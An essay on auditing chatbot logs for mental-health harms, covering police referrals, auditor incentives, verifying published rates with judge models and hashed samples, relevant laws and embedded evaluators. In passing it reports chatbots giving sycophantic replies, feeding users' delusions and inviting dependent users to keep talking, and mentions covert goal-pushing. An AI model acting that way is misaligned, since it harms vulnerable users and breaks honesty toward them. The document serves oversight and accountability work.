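The most useful protection is to separate the audit team from the enforcement team. This should reduce safety very little, because live moderation is better able to catch emergencies. The auditors should receive logs without account identifiers and report only totals. Because they may still find an explicit, current threat to someone's life, the company should write a narrow rule for such cases in advance. Under that rule, a separate team would decide whether to trace the account, using the same test as for any other referral.

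A promise not to use audit data against users supports this separation, but a court can override it and a new owner may not honour it. The promise is much more reliable if the company deletes the labels for individual conversations after calculating the rates.

If companies published their thresholds, users would know when their privacy ends, and outsiders could see when the rules change. A company can publish its standard for referrals, with examples and the date of each revision, while keeping its classifiers' settings secret. This responds to the usual objection, which is that published thresholds help people evade detection. An attacker who learns that OpenAI reports credible and imminent threats, for example, learns little that he couldn't have guessed.

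A person must confirm a finding before anyone reports it to the police, but reviewers can disagree, as trained staff did after reading the same material in the Tumbler Ridge case. Two reviewers could judge each serious case independently, with a clinician to settle disagreements. The reviewers should also read ChatGPT's side of the conversation and, where the law allows, include it in anything they send to the police.

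OpenAI lets people appeal bans, which works because the company can restore an account, but an appeal can't undo a police visit. Telling a user before referring them to the police could also endanger the intended victim, so the company should normally tell the user once the danger has passed. The user could then correct the record and complain if the referral was careless.

The number of referrals alone doesn't show whether they were justified. A total of 200 could mean that 200 attacks were prevented or that 200 harmless users, such as novelists, were frightened. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't break its figure down by country or outcome, give an earlier figure for comparison, or state how many conversations the referrals came from. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that, but hasn't committed to including these details.

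OpenAI already publishes more about government requests for user data than about its own referrals to the police. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that in the second half of 2025 it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. An equivalent table for referrals would list the number of accounts flagged by software, read by reviewers and referred to the police, along with what the police found. The police won't always report back, so the table would need a row for unknown outcomes.

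Even a complete table of referrals would omit the people reviewers decided not to report. The company could ask independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of those cases, with names removed, and publish how often they disagreed with the reviewers. Frequent disagreement would reveal an unclear reporting threshold before another attack did.

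## Who can audit the logs, and who can check the result?

A company can audit its own chatbot or hire an outside evaluator. Regulators and independent researchers can also try, using whatever records they can get. The auditors with the best access tend to depend most on the company, so outsiders need a way to check what those auditors publish.

### Four auditors and their incentives

The company that runs the chatbot has the best data. It can sample every kind of conversation, link one person's chats, and look up the system prompt and model version behind each reply. It also has a lot to lose from a bad result. In February 2026, OpenAI said a court had brought together a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding. Lawyers in such cases would study any published rate of harmful replies.

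There is a commercial conflict too. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* points out that while OpenAI tries to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users, it also wants people in general to depend more on its products. (The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival.)

A company can mislead people without falsifying anything, for example by tracking ten behaviours and publishing only the three that improved. It could prevent suspicion of selective reporting by announcing in advance what it will measure and when it will publish the results, good or bad.

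Companies do have reasons to publish. Sharma and colleagues say they wanted to raise awareness of worrying patterns and help people design assistants that support human autonomy. Publishing also lets other developers look for the same faults in their own chatbots, and readers may notice something the company missed. For example, OpenAI published a model reply to a user who preferred chatbots to people. Platformer noticed that the reply ended with a question about what made talking to ChatGPT better, which invites a dependent user to keep talking and to compliment ChatGPT.

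A company that publishes its findings gets headlines about millions of troubled users, while a rival that never looked for them gets none. A rule requiring every large company to publish would remove this disadvantage. Without one, each company decides whether to release updates. Platformer hoped for new figures from OpenAI within six months to a year, but none seem to have appeared.

A contracted evaluator can see whatever the contract allows, which may include random samples of logs. Its reputation gives it a reason to be honest, but it also wants the next contract, and the client usually decides what it examines. Even an honest audit can therefore be too narrow. When Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit of Clio, for example, critics objected that the audit hadn't covered attackers who plant conversations.

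A regulator may be able to demand records that a company wouldn't volunteer, and it doesn't depend on the company for income. But it may lack the staff to analyse the records, and a company can challenge its demands in court, as OpenAI did in British Columbia. A government that collects private chats could also use them against the people who wrote them.

Independent researchers can usually publish what they find, but they have to rely on donated or public logs, and they aren't always financially independent. The Stanford-led team behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* discloses a gift from OpenAI and free use of models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI (2025) has also offered grants for outside work on mental health, including datasets and rubrics that could inform its own safety work. OpenAI's support doesn't seem to have softened the Stanford-led study, which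 reported very damaging behaviour by GPT-4o. Researchers can also be tempted to overstate harm, since alarming results attract more attention than reassuring ones.

### Checking a published rate

To check a rate, an outsider needs five things:

1. The full rubric, with examples of borderline cases.
2. The judge's prompts, model version and settings.
3. The sampling frame, including dates, products and exclusions.
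4. The judge's error rates on conversations like those in the audit.
5. A re-run of the measurement on the stored logs.

The first four help an outsider decide whether the method is sound. Only a re-run can show whether the company followed it. Three prominent audits compare as follows:

| | Sharma and colleagues | OpenAI, October 2025 | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
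|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Full | General description | Full, with examples |
| Judge's prompts | Public | Not given | Public, with code |
| Sampling frame | Dates, product and exclusions | "Recent" traffic, with no dates or sample size | Recruitment and exclusions |
| Error rates | Small check on 50 conversations | None for finding users at risk | Agreement for each code |
| Re-run | Needs Anthropic's help | Needs OpenAI's help | Labels public, full logs withheld |

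Anyone can recalculate the Stanford-led team's statistics from its public labels, but checking whether the labels are right would require the logs. Withholding the logs was reasonable because they contain intimate and sometimes traumatic material. Even with the logs, a second run wouldn't reproduce every label, because the team ran its judge model at a setting that introduces some randomness. The judge was also a preview model that Google may withdraw.

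OpenAI's figures show why the rubric matters. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI described the rise from 27% to 92% in its mental-health tests as better compliance with its desired behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives scores of 0.273 and 0.926 for what appears to be the same test, but describes the test as checking only that the model produced no disallowed content. That could be a much lower standard, because a reply may contain nothing forbidden and still fail to suggest any help. An outsider with the judge's prompt could find out which description is right.

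OpenAI released more for its earlier research with MIT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives a public link to its 25 classifiers. Some check a whole conversation for signs such as loneliness, while others check for particular chatbot behaviour, such as using pet names. OpenAI cautions that the classifiers describe broad patterns and may misclassify individual conversations. Because they were public, Steven Adler could run them on Allan Brooks's transcripts, which he couldn't have done with the unpublished methods behind the October figures.

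Anthropic's study of personal guidance falls between these examples. It explains the sampling and names the judge and its criteria, but the main write-up doesn't give the judge's error rates.

### Re-running an audit inside the company

An outsider can have a measurement repeated while the logs stay with the company. The company lists all eligible conversations by code number and publishes a hash of the list, which is a short string calculated from the list that will almost certainly change if anyone alters it. The outsider then supplies a random number that determines which conversations enter the sample. The company can't quietly remove an embarrassing conversation after learning it was sampled, because the hash would no longer match.

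The company could still leave conversations off the original list. The outsider could check for this by comparing the length of the list with independent records of traffic, such as bills from a cloud provider.

When a behaviour is rare, the outsider should check the flagged conversations separately. Sharma and colleagues found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs. If reviewers read a random 200 of these and confirmed 150, about 855 of the 1,140 would be true cases, and the published rate of 0.076% would fall to about 0.057%. Reviewers could also read a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the judge missed.

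Anthropic's rule against viewing user data without permission would prevent people from doing this check on ordinary conversations. A second judge model could do part of it automatically. If that model comes from another developer who has released it for anyone to run, Anthropic can run it on its own servers without sending the logs elsewhere. A large gap between the two judges' results would be a good reason to ask some users for permission to read their conversations, since the disagreement alone wouldn't show which judge was right.

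### Which laws reach the logs?

Help Net Security notes that most current rules on emotional harm from chatbots rely on telling users they are talking to a machine. A company can comply with such a rule without reading its logs. The article also reports research in which warnings failed to protect even a rational user from a sycophantic chatbot.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It has also banned systems that distort behaviour in such ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The second ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so logs could be important evidence. The ban may not protect a lonely adult who is neither disabled nor poor.

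Neither ban requires companies to audit logs or gives researchers a right to see them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information to assess compliance, and can run its own tests on a model. The power to demand information might extend to logs, but the developers' duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and the risks of the models. The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, so they don't cover a judge that reads text for signs of loneliness.

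Since 29 October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has given approved researchers the right to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Researchers could try to use this right to study Grok's replies on X, for example, because X is a designated platform. A popular chatbot is covered only if it also counts as a platform or search engine.

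California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to publish details of it. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number has to come from records of use, but the law doesn't require operators to report the total number of conversations about suicide, so the number doesn't show what share led to a referral. A company that gave referrals in 9,000 of 10,000 such conversations would report a smaller number than one that gave them in 10,000 of 30,000, even though it had responded far better.

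China's interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, set emotional boundaries and call on companies to prevent overdependence, according to Help Net Security. A company would struggle to show that it had prevented overdependence without measuring how people use its chatbot over time, but doing so wouldn't by itself let outsiders check the measurements.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The commission can therefore learn about the companies' internal audits, but it decides what to release to the public.

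In a letter dated 9 December, 42 US Attorneys General (2025) asked 13 companies for much broader changes to deal with sycophantic and delusional replies. They wanted independent audits that regulators could review, a public log of incidents, and published statistics on complaints. They also asked the companies to let academics test models before release and publish the findings without the companies' approval. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit.

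The letter is a demand rather than a law, though its signatories say that failing to add safeguards may violate existing state laws. They ask for audits of models, so a company might argue that tests on invented prompts were enough. They also say that companies must keep monitoring for harmful replies after release, but they don't specify a random sample of conversations, and complaint statistics can't replace one.

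### Sharing reports of harm

Drug companies have to report serious side effects to regulators, who look for patterns across many patients. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends a similar system for chatbots, in which companies would share anonymised records of harm with researchers and public-health authorities through secure repositories. Companies would also share borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, because these might reveal early warning signs.

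Part of such a system already exists in Europe. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the Commission's AI Office. This duty doesn't cover borderline cases or ordinary sycophancy, and it might not cover a small companion app that runs on someone else's model.

Reports of harm can't show how common it is unless companies also report how many conversations they examined. If one company examines 10,000 conversations and finds four cases, its rate is 0.04%. Another that examines a million and finds 100 has a rate of 0.01%, though it reports 25 times as many cases. Ranking companies by their number of reports would penalise the one that examined more conversations.

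Reading 1,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of labor, which the largest companies, such as OpenAI, could easily afford. The maker of a small companion app might struggle with the cost, but exempting small companies could leave some of the riskiest products unaudited. Regulators could instead provide a shared rubric and judge, and require less frequent audits from companies with few users.

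Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because reports could expose users and business secrets. The repository could keep detailed cases in a secure research room and publish only totals. Companies should have less freedom to withhold the rates. The Stanford-led team argues that companies should publish their safety results whatever the outcome instead of treating them as proprietary.

Companies may also game a published metric. The Attorneys General want safety outcomes to affect how companies assess their leaders and staff. This would encourage managers to reduce harm, but also to narrow the definition of sycophancy or train the chatbot to avoid phrases that the judge recognises. An outside evaluator could keep a second rubric and judge secret during each round, publish them afterwards, and use new ones in the next. If the public score improved much more than the secret one, the company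 would need to explain the difference.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to that of its staff, but answers to an outside organisation. They could read system prompts, compare audits with training records, and see results the company chose not to publish. This would help most with investigating covert goal-pushing, which requires such records.

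Working closely with the company could also weaken the evaluator's independence. An evaluator who shares an office with the safety team may come to accept its assumptions, and the company can keep them busy with harmless projects. Confidentiality agreements might stop the evaluator from publishing the most important findings.

These risks depend largely on the terms of the audit. Companies could pay into a common fund that an outside body uses to hire evaluators for fixed periods, so that no company could dismiss an evaluator over an unwelcome result. A company could be allowed to remove personal data and security details from a report before publication, but not to change its conclusions. The evaluator should also publish a list of the records they asked for and didn't get. Readers who knew that a company had refused to provide a random sample of conversations, for instance, could better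 judge how much weight to give its own figures.
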